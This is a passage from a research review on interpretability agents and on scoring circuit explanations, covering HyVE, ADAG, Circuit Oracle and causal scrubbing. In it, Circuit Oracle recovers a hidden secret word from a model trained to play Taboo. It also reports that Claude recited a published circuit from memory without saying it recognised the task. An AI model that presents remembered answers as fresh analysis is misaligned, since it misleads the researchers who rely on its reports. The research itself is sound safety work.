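Without validation, GPT-5.4's score on whole tasks fell by only three points. This drop could be chance, since its score on a smaller set of tasks varied by about four points between runs. Validation may also have helped GPT-5.4 less because nearly half of its code failed. These results are better evidence that experiments help than the comparison with the one-shot system, at least for models that can run them reliably.

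The experiments are expensive, however. Running HyVE on the whole benchmark cost about $148 with Claude and $34 with Gemini, or roughly 91 and 21 cents per part. At those rates, analysing the 42 features in the smaller Dallas graph would cost about $38 with Claude or $9 with Gemini, compared with about 5 cents for the label-based pipeline of Patel and colleagues.

### Where the runs go wrong

The initial hypotheses were rarely the problem. For 17 circuit parts, Khan and colleagues checked whether each hypothesis followed from HyVE's own observations. For GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, the observations fully supported 16 of the 17 hypotheses and partly supported the other. Only Qwen3-Coder often invented details, such as specific roles for individual neurons.

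The tests were weaker. On the same 17 parts, two people rated how well each plan tested its hypothesis, from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.71, Gemini's 1.41, Claude's 1.24 and Qwen3-Coder's 0.71. The raters often disagreed, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

A common fault was to test only part of the hypothesis. In a transformer that detects spam words, an MLP only checks whether the current word is on a list. HyVE suggested that the MLP combines information from earlier words, and planned to test this by patching the MLP and removing one of its neurons. A drop in performance would show that the MLP matters, but not that it uses earlier words.

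Coding errors also stopped agents from completing well-designed tests. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but completed the fewest, while Claude completed more of its tests but designed them less well. Typical errors included arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions, and positions that were off by one because of the marker at the start of the text. Khan and colleagues think that simpler, more restrictive tools would prevent many of these errors.

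Failed tests can be hard to notice in the final explanation. If HyVE runs out of attempts, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative answer and moves on. The part still gets a tag and a fluent description, much like a part that passed a careful test. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible so people can review them.

### An agent without a fixed procedure

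HyVE's procedure requires it to attempt a causal test. To see what happens without this requirement, Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Claude Code used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and received the same information, but did not have to follow a set procedure.

Claude Code changed the transformer's activity and measured the result in only 15 of the 31 cases. It relied on observation alone in 12 others, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the transformer. It still described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE, with both scoring 0.767, but HyVE did better on tags and part descriptions.

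Readers can't tell from the task description alone which cases involved a causal test. The agent had the tools to run one in every case but didn't always use them, so giving a capable model the means to intervene evidently isn't enough to make it do so.

### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit in an ordinary language model. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had studied how Llama-3-8B answers prompts such as "42 + 20 + 15 =" without writing out any steps. They looked for the least computation that would still give the right answer.

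They first removed communication between tokens in the early layers. For each token, they replaced the activity after those layers with its average over many sums that had the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. This kept general information, such as the fact that the prompt is a sum, but removed information about the other numbers. The model still worked when they did this to the first 15 of its 32 layers. The last token then needed to attend to the numbers in only two layers, numbered 15 and 16, and could finish the calculation alone. This reduced model gave the right answer on 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right.

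Khan and colleagues chose ten parts for HyVE to explain. They worked out the correct roles themselves, using 99 sums of the form A + B + C that the model answered correctly:

| Part | Role | Accuracy after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | Carries A to the last token | 19% |
| Head 15.13 | Carries B | 37% |
| Head 15.3 | Carries C | 75% |
| Head 15.31 | Backup for C | 98%, or 41% if 15.3 is also removed |
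| Head 16.1 | Second backup for C | No drop, or 12% if 15.3 and 15.31 are also removed |
| MLP in layer 20 | Prepares information for the calculation | 74% |
| MLP in layer 29 | Related to the answer but not needed | 100% |
| MLP in layer 31 | Related to the answer but not needed | 99% |
| Heads 26.3 and 28.18 | Related to the answer but not needed | 100% for each |

The last four parts were included to mislead the agent. Under the logit lens, their outputs appear to favor the correct answer, but removing any one of them has almost no effect. The layer 31 MLP has the strongest signal of all, yet it raises the scores of the three original numbers almost as much as the score of their sum.

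Three people rated HyVE's descriptions:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini's result is surprising because it wrote the best descriptions on the small transformers. Here, it often took a signal related to the answer as evidence that the part produces the answer. A late head may contain information about the sum only because earlier parts computed it. There are fewer chances to make this mistake with the small transformers, because Gupta and colleagues trained them so that parts outside the circuit don't affect the output. Ten parts are too few to rank the models reliably, but the gap between eight correct descriptions and one is large enough to suggest that good results on the benchmark don't guarantee good results on real circuits.

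Claude corrected its first explanation of head 16.1 by testing it. The head attends mostly to C, so Claude first proposed that it was one of the main heads carrying C to the last token. But accuracy did not drop when Claude removed the head, which refuted the hypothesis. Claude then suggested that the head was a backup and tested this by removing the two stronger heads for C as well, and accuracy fell sharply. An explainer that had seen only the attention pattern would probably have kept the first explanation.

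Backups like this are a general problem for tests that remove parts one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in such tests. Its method first removes the main parts, then looks for other parts whose removal now does more damage than before. For example, removing head 15.31 lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points in the full model but by 33 points once head 15.3 is gone.

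The same problem could affect the reference answers. The accuracy figures for the MLPs in layers 29 and 31 come from removing each one separately. If each can compensate for the loss of the other, both may matter to the calculation, and an agent that said so would have lost marks for a correct explanation.

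## How do labels become an account of the whole computation?

An agent like HyVE can correctly describe what a small transformer does without having worked out how its parts do it. A circuit narrative has to explain that mechanism, which takes more than labels. Suppose we know only that one group of features on the Dallas prompt represents Texas and that another promotes "Austin". These labels fit a model that uses the Texas features to reach "Austin", but they fit equally well a model that has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin and whose Texas features are active but contribute nothing.

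A narrative has to specify which group of features acts on which, and whether it raises or lowers the other's activity. If several routes lead to the answer, it also has to specify which of them mattered. Words like "first" and "then" add a claim about order, which the graph's edges support only for connected groups. Most narratives also imply what would happen if someone changed a part of the computation. For example, "the model gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas" suggests that the answer would change without the Texas features.

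### Four sentences about Dallas

A short narrative for the Dallas graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku could read:

"Dallas" activates features for Texas. Independently, "capital" activates features that promote names of capitals. Together, these features make "Austin" the most likely answer. A weaker path from "Dallas" to "Austin" bypasses the Texas features, so the model would probably still answer correctly if someone removed them.

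All four sentences sound reasonable. They contain at least nine claims, and the experiments described earlier support some of these much better than others:

| Claim | Supported by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One group represents Texas | Label, intervention | Texts about Texas activate it, and swapping in California features gave "Sacramento" |
| Dallas activates this group | Edge | "Dallas" has an edge to "Texas" |
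| The word "capital" activates another group | Edge | "capital" has an edge to "say a capital" |
| That group promotes names of capitals | Label, intervention | After inhibiting it, the model's answers weren't capitals |
| It doesn't depend on Dallas | Intervention | Inhibiting the Dallas features left it mostly unchanged |
| Both groups promote "Austin" | Edge | Both have edges to "say Austin" |
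| Another route skips Texas | Edge | A direct path runs from Dallas to Austin |
| This route is weaker | Nothing | None of the interventions separates the two routes |
| The model would still answer "Austin" without the Texas features | Nothing | The swap suppressed these features but also activated California ones |

Inhibiting the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features, but the method makes that result nearly automatic, so the table doesn't list it as support from an intervention. The claim about independence needs an intervention, because a missing edge in a simplified graph could mean either that there is no connection or that pruning removed a weak one.

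The two unsupported claims determine how much the two-step computation matters. If the model would answer "Austin" just as confidently without Texas, the path through Texas exists but isn't necessary. Setting only the Texas features to zero would test this. ADAG's experiment on Llama 3.1 8B came close to this test by removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster, after which "Austin" still had a probability of 52.7%. But that cluster seems to cover both the city and the state, so removing it may have weakened both routes.

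### How ADAG turns two descriptions into a name

The automatic systems described so far mostly stop short of explaining the whole computation. Neuronpedia's labelling method, which Lin introduced, describes single features, and the pipeline of Patel and colleagues produces named groups. ADAG's summariser merges each cluster's input and output descriptions into a short name.

The summariser receives the descriptions of all the clusters at once, usually with some of the strongest examples, and must give each cluster a distinctive name. If a cluster mainly suppresses outputs, the summariser puts its name inside "not[...]", so the short name still shows that the effect is negative. The instructions forbid vague words, including "lookup", "recall" and "mapping". This makes the names more concrete, but it also rules out words one would use to describe an operation, such as recalling a state's capital.

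ADAG uses a diagram to show how the clusters affect one another, and the summariser isn't instructed to explain these effects. For the Dallas question, the diagram keeps only the 50 strongest edges between clusters and hides any cluster left without edges. Arora and colleagues wrote the paper's explanation of what happens in the diagram themselves.

Results for a larger model, Qwen3 32B, show why someone writing a narrative can't rely on the cluster names. Arora and colleagues removed 16 clusters one at a time on the Dallas question, and the probability of "Austin" stayed above 99% in 14 cases. Removing "Austin Dallas capital" reduced it to 2.6%, which fits the name, but removing "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced it further, to 1.0%.

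A narrator given only the names would probably leave the Sacramento cluster out of an account of a computation about Texas, or say it promotes a competing answer. In their text, Arora and colleagues call it a broad capitals cluster, which fits the result much better. The request for distinctive names may have led to the misleading label, since "Sacramento" distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours better than "capitals" does.

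ADAG's success in naming the "Dallas Texas" cluster in Llama is weaker evidence that its summariser could name an unfamiliar circuit, because the only worked example in the summariser's instructions is a cluster that responds to Dallas, promotes Texas and is named "Texas". The example can't explain the steering results, however.

### Answering questions by walking the graph

An agent can also look for the answer to a particular question instead of describing everything. In *Circuit Oracle* (2026), presented at two ICML workshops, Tan, Kabir and colleagues built a system of several agents that takes a question such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" and follows edges from node to node through an attribution graph of transcoder features.

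On the Dallas graph, we could ask whether the model uses the state to find the capital. An agent might start at the output "Austin", look up which features contributed most to it, then look up what contributed to those. If it found Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin", it could answer yes and name the path. Because the agent follows edges, it can use information that an explainer reading only labels doesn't have.

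The agents are language models with no extra training. For each kind of question, they receive a "skill", a set of written instructions and tools, such as one for steering transcoder features. This makes the system easy to extend to new kinds of questions.

One test concerns probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A probe can give the right answers for the wrong reason. For instance, a probe meant to distinguish nurses from professors in short biographies might rely on whether the text contains "she" or "he". Circuit Oracle has to detect such spurious features in the probe's circuit.

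In another test, the subject model has learned to play Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Circuit Oracle has to find the secret word. Tan and colleagues report that, on both tasks, Circuit Oracle did about as well as, or better than, methods that were designed for the specific task and don't use an attribution graph.

This suggests that agents can get useful information from these graphs, but it doesn't show how much the edges helped. The label of a single feature might reveal a secret word without the agent tracing how that feature affects the output. A useful control would give the same agents the labels without the edges. If they did just as well, their success would be good evidence that the labels are informative, but not that the agents can explain a computation.

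Both tasks also have short answers that someone can check. An agent could find the right word and still give a wrong account of how the model stores or hides it.

### Names and effects in harmful medical advice

ADAG's largest practical test concerns the prompt about pills that sometimes gets dangerous advice from Llama 3.1 8B. Chowdhury and colleagues, who found the prompt, also tested about 150 variants with similar meaning but different wording. The share of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5% across the variants. Arora and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the model caused this variation.

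They traced a circuit for every variant, starting from the last token before the model's answer, and grouped the neurons into 20 clusters. For each cluster, they correlated its attribution on each variant with the share of harmful answers to that variant. A positive correlation means harmful answers are more common on variants where the cluster contributes more.

They then steered each cluster on the original prompt, setting its activity to zero or doubling it, and generated 50 answers each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answers were harmful. It rated 28% of the unsteered answers harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues had reported 5.5% for the same prompt, using a different judge and different instructions, so the absolute rates depend a lot on the judging method.

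The table shows six of the clusters:

| Cluster name | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful after removal | Harmful after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |
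| advice safety refusal | +0.74 | 46% | 42% |

For the clusters in the top two rows, the correlation and steering results agree. Harmful answers were less common on variants where "pills safety redirect" contributed more, and removing that cluster made harmful answers much more common. "Ridiculous-to-introductory" showed the opposite pattern on both measures. These two independent kinds of evidence support the claim that the clusters influence the model's advice, although a reader could learn almost nothing from the second cluster's name.

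Removing "pills safety redirect" also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Since the judge rated 88% of the answers harmful, it must have rated at least 9% both harmful and incoherent. Some of the increase in harmful answers may therefore come from general damage to the model.

Like "medication safety deflection", several other clusters have effects that don't match their names. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" should have made the model safer, but it doubled the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 56%. "Advice safety refusal" has the strongest positive correlation of all 20 clusters, so it contributed more on the variants where the model refused less. The rate of harmful answers rose whether Arora and colleagues removed this cluster or doubled it.

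The text of the paper calls the "urgent medication reminders" cluster "medical pronouns". Arora and colleagues suggest that it is responsible for following instructions in general, which would explain why removing it stopped the harmful answers without making any answers incoherent. But a narrator given only one of the two names would be unlikely to reach this explanation.

The correlations aren't a reliable guide either. The sign of the correlation matched the direction of the difference between doubling and removal for 11 of the 20 clusters, about what we would expect by chance. Many of the differences are small enough to be noise, but even among the 11 clusters where doubling and removal differed by more than 15 percentage points, the sign was right for only six.

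This may be because the variants differ in many ways at once. A cluster can contribute more on the risky variants because it responds to some phrase they share, even if another part of the model causes the harmful answers. Even a strong correlation is therefore not enough to support a narrative in which a cluster "leads to" harmful advice.

### What a fluent account leaves out

The main objection to circuit narratives is that they can be convincing without being right. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that explanations in general can be fluent and persuasive but fail to capture the intermediate computations behind an output. It separates this persuasiveness, called plausibility, from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Researchers can only estimate faithfulness indirectly, and the available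 tests may measure different aspects of it.

A circuit narrative has to leave things out, and readers can't tell from it how much is missing. A narrative about the named groups in the hand-annotated Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B could be accurate in every sentence and still omit at least one step from the paths that carry 70% of the influence, and its wording would be the same if the figure were 95%.

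Explanations also often omit inhibition. The usual explanation of the Dallas question includes only parts that promote something, but ADAG gave "not[...]" names to 11 of the 25 clusters that it steered on this question in Llama. Omitting these 11 seems fairly harmless here. When Arora and colleagues removed them one at a time, the probability of "Austin" stayed between 95.3% and 98.4%, compared with 96.5% originally.

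It matters more when the model is less certain. On the question whose answer is Atlanta, Llama tends to answer "Georgia" instead. With an irrelevant cluster about Jacksonville removed, "Georgia" still had a probability of 62.5% and "Atlanta" 33.6%. Removing "capital city first token" raised "Georgia" to 96.5%, so it strengthened a mistake the model was already making. Removing the cluster "not[direct capital answers]" lowered "Atlanta" to 15.9%, though one would expect it to rise.

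The cluster's longer description explains this. The cluster suppresses state names as well as capitals, so removing it can help the wrong answer more than the right one. In ADAG's other set of names, what appears to be the same cluster is called "not[geography answers]", which fits both effects. A narrative based on the first name would get the sign of the effect on "Atlanta" wrong, even though the description behind that name was reasonable.

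Parallel routes cause a similar problem. As the experiments on Llama show, removing a part can leave much of the answer's probability in place. An explanation such as "the model answers 'Austin' because it has identified Texas" suggests a single cause, unless the writer also says how much of the effect remains without that cause.

A language model may also write its narrative from memory, as Claude and GPT-5 did for GPT-2's name circuit in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). The same could happen with the Dallas circuit, which is now well known, so a good narrative about it is weak evidence that an explainer can describe an unfamiliar graph.

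These omissions matter more now that developers use attribution graphs to assess their own models. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes experiments with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic describes them as practical tools for investigating behaviour. People who use an account of a graph to interpret a safety problem need to know which of its claims have been tested.

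### Linking sentences to evidence

A simple remedy is to make the writer cite specific evidence. Patel and colleagues automatically annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text, then had a language model select the ones that seemed worth a person's time. For every graph, the model had to justify its decision in one sentence that named specific supernodes or features, so that a person could go straight to them.

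This makes invented parts easy to catch, but a sentence about real parts can still be wrong. For example, "The Texas group suppresses 'say Austin'" refers to two real groups but gets the sign of their connection wrong. It would be better to link such a sentence to the edge as well, including its sign and strength, so that a program could check many claims about direction.

Researchers in a neighbouring field are trying a more thorough version. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) studies a system that predicts the course of dementia. An attribution method estimates which data mattered for a prediction, and a language model turns the result into text. The paper evaluates this text by splitting it into individual claims, following a method that others developed for checking facts in long answers.

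Applying this to a circuit would give a table like the one for the Dallas narrative, with a different check for each kind of claim. A claim about what a group represents needs a test of the group's label. A claim that one group acts on another needs an edge with the right sign between them. A claim that something has no effect needs the unpruned graph or an intervention, and a claim about what would happen after a change can only be checked by making that change.

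Few studies have yet tested narratives in this form directly. Khan and colleagues graded HyVE's summaries of whole tasks, and Circuit Oracle's tasks have right and wrong answers, but neither measures what share of a written account's claims are true. Methods for scoring a whole explanation address part of this problem.

Neuronpedia lets users test individual claims by steering nodes and supernodes directly in its graph view. Someone who writes that "Austin" depends on the Texas group can change that group and see what happens to the answer. Birardi and Paulo's swaps do something similar on a large scale, with 45,596 interventions in total. They test predictions based on a narrative about what happens when Texas replaces another state, but not whether the path described in the narrative is the main one.

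So far, most of these tests use short factual questions. Birardi has low confidence that probe prompting would work as well on long chains of reasoning. Long chains would also be harder to describe, because each sentence of the account might have to cover hundreds of tokens.

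## How can an explanation of a whole circuit be scored?

An explanation of a circuit can be wrong in three ways. Suppose an explainer model generates the explanation that the Dallas prompt activates features for Texas, which combine with features that promote capitals to produce "Austin". The circuit may be wrong because other parts of the model produce the answer. The circuit may be right but its parts mislabelled. Or the parts and labels may be correct, but the explanation may still lead to wrong predictions of the model's output when the city changes, for example because it leaves out a shortcut.

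Most scores test only one of these, so it helps to ask of each score which kind of mistake it could detect.

### Is it the right circuit?

The usual score for a circuit is its faithfulness. Researchers keep the connections in the circuit, replace the activity on all other connections with its values from a different prompt, and measure how much of the model's performance survives:

```
faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))
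```

Here *m* is typically the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and "nothing" is the model with every connection replaced. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

A high score doesn't show that the circuit is the only one that can do the task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences like "John gave a drink to" with the right name. They ran the search repeatedly and penalised later runs for reusing connections. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The search also found a circuit with just three connections, and it still found good circuits after any one of those three was removed.

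Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid mechanism among many. Their results clearly show that many small subnetworks of GPT-2 can do the task when everything else is switched off, but it is less clear that the full model uses them all. When they removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. Yet 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share matter a great deal, or other parts of the model interfere with the second circuit.

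Some differences between circuits come from the search rather than the model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which "A B C D ... A B C" should continue with "D", using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different connections, but the circuits for each kind of token also worked on the other kind. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance, which suggests that the models do not copy rare tokens in a special way. Repeating the search on tokens of the same frequency also gave different connections each time.

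The same study found that a common scoring shortcut makes circuits look much better than they are. The shortcut is to keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, instead of only the connections the search selected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The opposite mistake is to treat two mechanisms as one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, then extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

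| Circuit extracted from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, in equal parts | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The bottom row doesn't show that the circuit combines two mechanisms, and a language model asked to explain it would probably try to fit a single explanation to both. A circuit for a single task can also combine mechanisms. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. The transfer worked in only one direction in 86 pairs and in neither direction in 7.

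Both studies suggest testing a circuit on inputs that were not used to find it. A circuit found on the Dallas prompt should also explain the answers for Houston and Oakland before anyone describes it as how the model finds capitals.

Even a faithful circuit may contain parts that need no explanation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that removing 20% of the connections from two of the published circuits it examined had little effect on how well they approximated the model. An explainer would probably still find a plausible role for every component.

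Faithfulness is especially unreliable on a single prompt, which is what an attribution graph covers. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give the example of a multiple-choice question on which the full model scored −0.04, the model with a corrupted question −0.16, and the circuit 0.10. The usual formula gives a faithfulness of more than 2, because it divides by the small gap of 0.12 between the first two numbers. They propose a bounded alternative:

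```
1 − min( |m(model) − m(circuit)| / |m(model) − m(nothing)| , 1 )
```

The circuit's score differs from the model's by 0.14, which is more than the gap of 0.12, so this version gives 0. It also penalises a circuit for doing better than the model, which makes sense because an explanation is meant to reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes.

### Agreement with experts

Once researchers have settled on a circuit, they can check its labels by comparing them with labels written by experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, which describes the agent that analysed six published circuits, found several problems with this method.

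One problem is that the experts can be wrong, as with the supposed "previous token" head in Pythia-160M. The researchers also checked all 40 LLaMA-7B heads that an earlier paper had described as fetching the object from the right box. Across 500 examples, 28 of these heads attended most to the correct object less than half the time. For five heads, the output pointed to a wrong object from the prompt in more than half of the examples. The published label may still fairly describe what the heads do as a group, but it is a poor standard for scoring explanations of individual heads.

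Another problem is that the model may have memorised the published explanation. When Claude Opus 4.1 recited GPT-2's name circuit without any data, it put at least 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups. This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms. On the box task, Claude said it didn't know the published result, but it could still guess a similar algorithm from one example prompt.

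To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers gave it increasingly scrambled evidence about the name circuit:

```
evidence shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result
```

Claude's accuracy stayed about the same up to an α of roughly 0.7, then fell sharply as the evidence became more scrambled. Scrambling would make little difference if Claude were only reciting what it remembered, so memory can't account for all of its performance.

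The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret because Claude may have either used its memory to fill in what the noise hid or recovered the pattern from the noisy data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the recipient's name. With α at 0.6, the evidence would show 0.32 on the name and 0.48 on a random token. This is misleading on one prompt, but over ten prompts the random token keeps changing while the name gets attention every time. A cleaner test would use circuits that nobody had published when the explainer was trained.

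### Models with known programs

Models built to follow a known program, such as the 84 small transformers in AgenticInterpBench, avoid both problems. Researchers can use them to test whether an agent can work out a clean mechanism when one exists.

Trained networks are often less tidy than handmade ones. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) show this in *Causal Abstraction* with a small puzzle. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They set one network's weights by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer handle the first pair and the other four handle the second. When a network of the same design learned the task from examples, its weights did not reveal the algorithm. Each comparison was spread over many neurons, so researchers could find the two comparisons only after learning a rotation of the hidden activity. An explainer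 that labels neurons one at a time could score perfectly on the handmade network and fail on the trained one.

Chen and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that such benchmarks assume there is one true circuit to find. That assumption is fair for models trained to keep the computation in particular parts. But if ordinary models contain several equally good circuits, recovering the only one in such a model may not tell us much about ordinary models.

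Known programs may be most useful for checking whether a test works. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no special circuits for rare words in Pythia models, and wanted to know whether their tests were just too weak to detect them. They trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue in the prompt. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the transformers used different components for copying and recall. The tests correctly detected two mechanisms in these six, which makes the negative result for Pythia more convincing.

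### Swapping heads

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* also proposes a score that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, then exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers exchanged the QK circuits of two heads, then separately their OV circuits, and measured the change each time:

```
distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ · ( √JSD(QK swap) + √JSD(OV swap) )
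```

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token differ before and after the swap. It is 0 if they are identical. With a distance for every pair of heads, averaged over 40 prompts, they could calculate the silhouette score of any grouping, as ADAG does for its clusters:

| Circuit | Experts' groups | Agent, average | One-shot system, average | Random groups |
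|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name, GPT-2 Small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Recipient's name, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Colours of objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The sixth circuit, for completing years, has only one group of heads, so it has no silhouette score.

Random groups always do worst, which suggests that the distance is related to function. In four of the five circuits, groupings with a higher score tend to agree better with the experts' groupings. But the experts' own groups don't score very well, and on the colour task they score barely above 0. Results also vary a lot between runs. On acronyms, the agent's best run scores 0.30, almost twice the experts' score, but the agent's average is slightly negative.

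This score depends only on which heads the agent groups together, not on how it labels the groups. If the agent had correctly grouped the heads that copy the recipient's name but called them "punctuation heads", its score would be the same.

The distance can also be misleading. Exchanging the weights of two dormant backup heads would change almost nothing, so the heads would look alike even if they back up different functions. Two heads with the same function in distant layers could look different, because the residual stream contains different information at those layers.

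### Turning sentences into a hypothesis

None of these scores tests whether an explanation predicts what the model will do. Some methods described earlier test this for parts of a circuit, by running a program in place of a head's attention pattern or amplifying groups of features chosen by name. Testing a whole narrative takes more preparation, because an ordinary sentence is too vague to yield a specific prediction.

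Consider the claim that Texas features and "say a capital" features together produce "Austin". It doesn't specify which features count, at which tokens, or what the Texas group should do when the prompt is about Oakland. A formal version could start with a short program:

```
state   = state_containing(city)
request = what_the_prompt_asks_for
answer  = look_up(state, request)
```

Someone then has to match each variable to parts of the model. The `state` variable has to cover the features for every state in the test data. The six Texas features at the token "Dallas" aren't enough, since other features are active when the city is in California. The `request` variable corresponds to the "say a capital" group. To test it, we need prompts that ask for something else, such as the largest city.

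These decisions affect the score, and the original sentence doesn't specify them. If a language model does the translation, it could also correct a mistake in the narrative without anyone noticing. The formal version would then pass while the text people read remained wrong.

Geiger and colleagues give a general theory of when such a program is an accurate simplification of a network. The central test is the interchange intervention, which is a form of patching done on the program and the network in parallel. For Dallas and Oakland, it would work as follows:

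1. Run the program on the Dallas prompt, but give `state` the value it has for Oakland, which is California. The program now answers "Sacramento".
2. Run the model on the Dallas prompt, but replace the activity of all the state features with their activity on the Oakland prompt.
3. Check whether the model also answers "Sacramento".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the program and the model agree. If the model mostly relied on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, it would keep answering "Austin", and the test would count against the two-step account. The state features also stay at strengths the model produces by itself, so this tests their normal role more fairly than multiplying them by 20 does.

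The accuracy depends on which pairs of prompts we choose. If both prompts in a pair are about Dallas, nothing changes, so the pair will agree whenever the model knows the capital. With five cities in five states and all 25 ordered pairs, a model that ignored its state features would still score 20% if it knew all five capitals.

### Causal scrubbing, with Dallas as the example

The interchange test checks whether the model's answer changes when the program's answer does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead tests changes to the model's activity that shouldn't affect its answer if the hypothesis is right. It makes as many of these changes as possible at once, then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

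For the Dallas prompt, we could do the following:

1. Replace the state features' activity with their activity on another prompt about Texas, such as one about Houston. According to the hypothesis, only the state matters.
2. Replace the activity of the "say a capital" group with its activity on any other prompt that asks for a capital, such as the one about Oakland.
3. Replace everything else that feeds into the answer with activity from a random prompt, perhaps one that asks for the largest city in the state containing Reno.
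4. Work backwards through the model in the same way. For instance, if the state features should depend only on the name of the city, replace all their other inputs too.
5. Repeat this with many random choices and average the results.

If the explanation is complete, the model should still answer "Austin". But the narrative we started with left out the direct path from Dallas to Austin. That path belongs to "everything else", so it now carries information about Reno, and "Austin" should become less likely. We could add the direct path to the hypothesis and see how much the score recovers. This would estimate how much the path matters, which none of the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

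Causal scrubbing replaces a part's activity with activity from other prompts because the claim under test is usually that the part carries no relevant information, not that the model would work without it. Setting a part to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs naturally, so a drop in performance might reflect general damage.

Redwood Research tried the method on induction heads in a two-layer model. On text where induction should help, the standard explanation, in which the head matches a single token, recovered only 35% of the model's performance. A hypothesis that allowed the head to match three consecutive tokens and included several other routes for information recovered 86%. The standard explanation therefore leaves out much of what induction heads do, even though they are among the best understood kinds of head.

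They also tested a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Explanations that covered either of two mechanisms in detail recovered 88% and 84% of its performance, but an explanation that covered both in detail recovered only 72%. A more detailed explanation contains more claims that can be wrong, so testing it involves more replacements. We can fairly compare the scores of two explanations only if the explanations are about equally specific. For example, an explanation that treats the whole model as a single step from prompt to answer would recover 100% of the performance without explaining anything.

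### Wrong explanations that pass

A false explanation can also do well on these tests. If the data contains only one city for each state, causal scrubbing can't distinguish features for Texas from features for Dallas, because both hypotheses allow the same replacements. Adding Houston to the data solves this, and would also show whether ADAG's "Dallas Texas" cluster in Llama represents the state or the city.

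An explanation can score too high if it leaves out the parts of a circuit that suppress the right answer. Scrubbing gives these parts random inputs, which may stop them from suppressing the answer and so improve the model's performance. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to expose what it left out. This problem matters for language models' explanations, which often mention only the parts that promote the answer.

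The interchange test has a different weakness when researchers train a map to find the variable inside the network. Earlier work had shown that an arbitrarily complicated map can match any algorithm to any network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple linear maps can also produce false matches.

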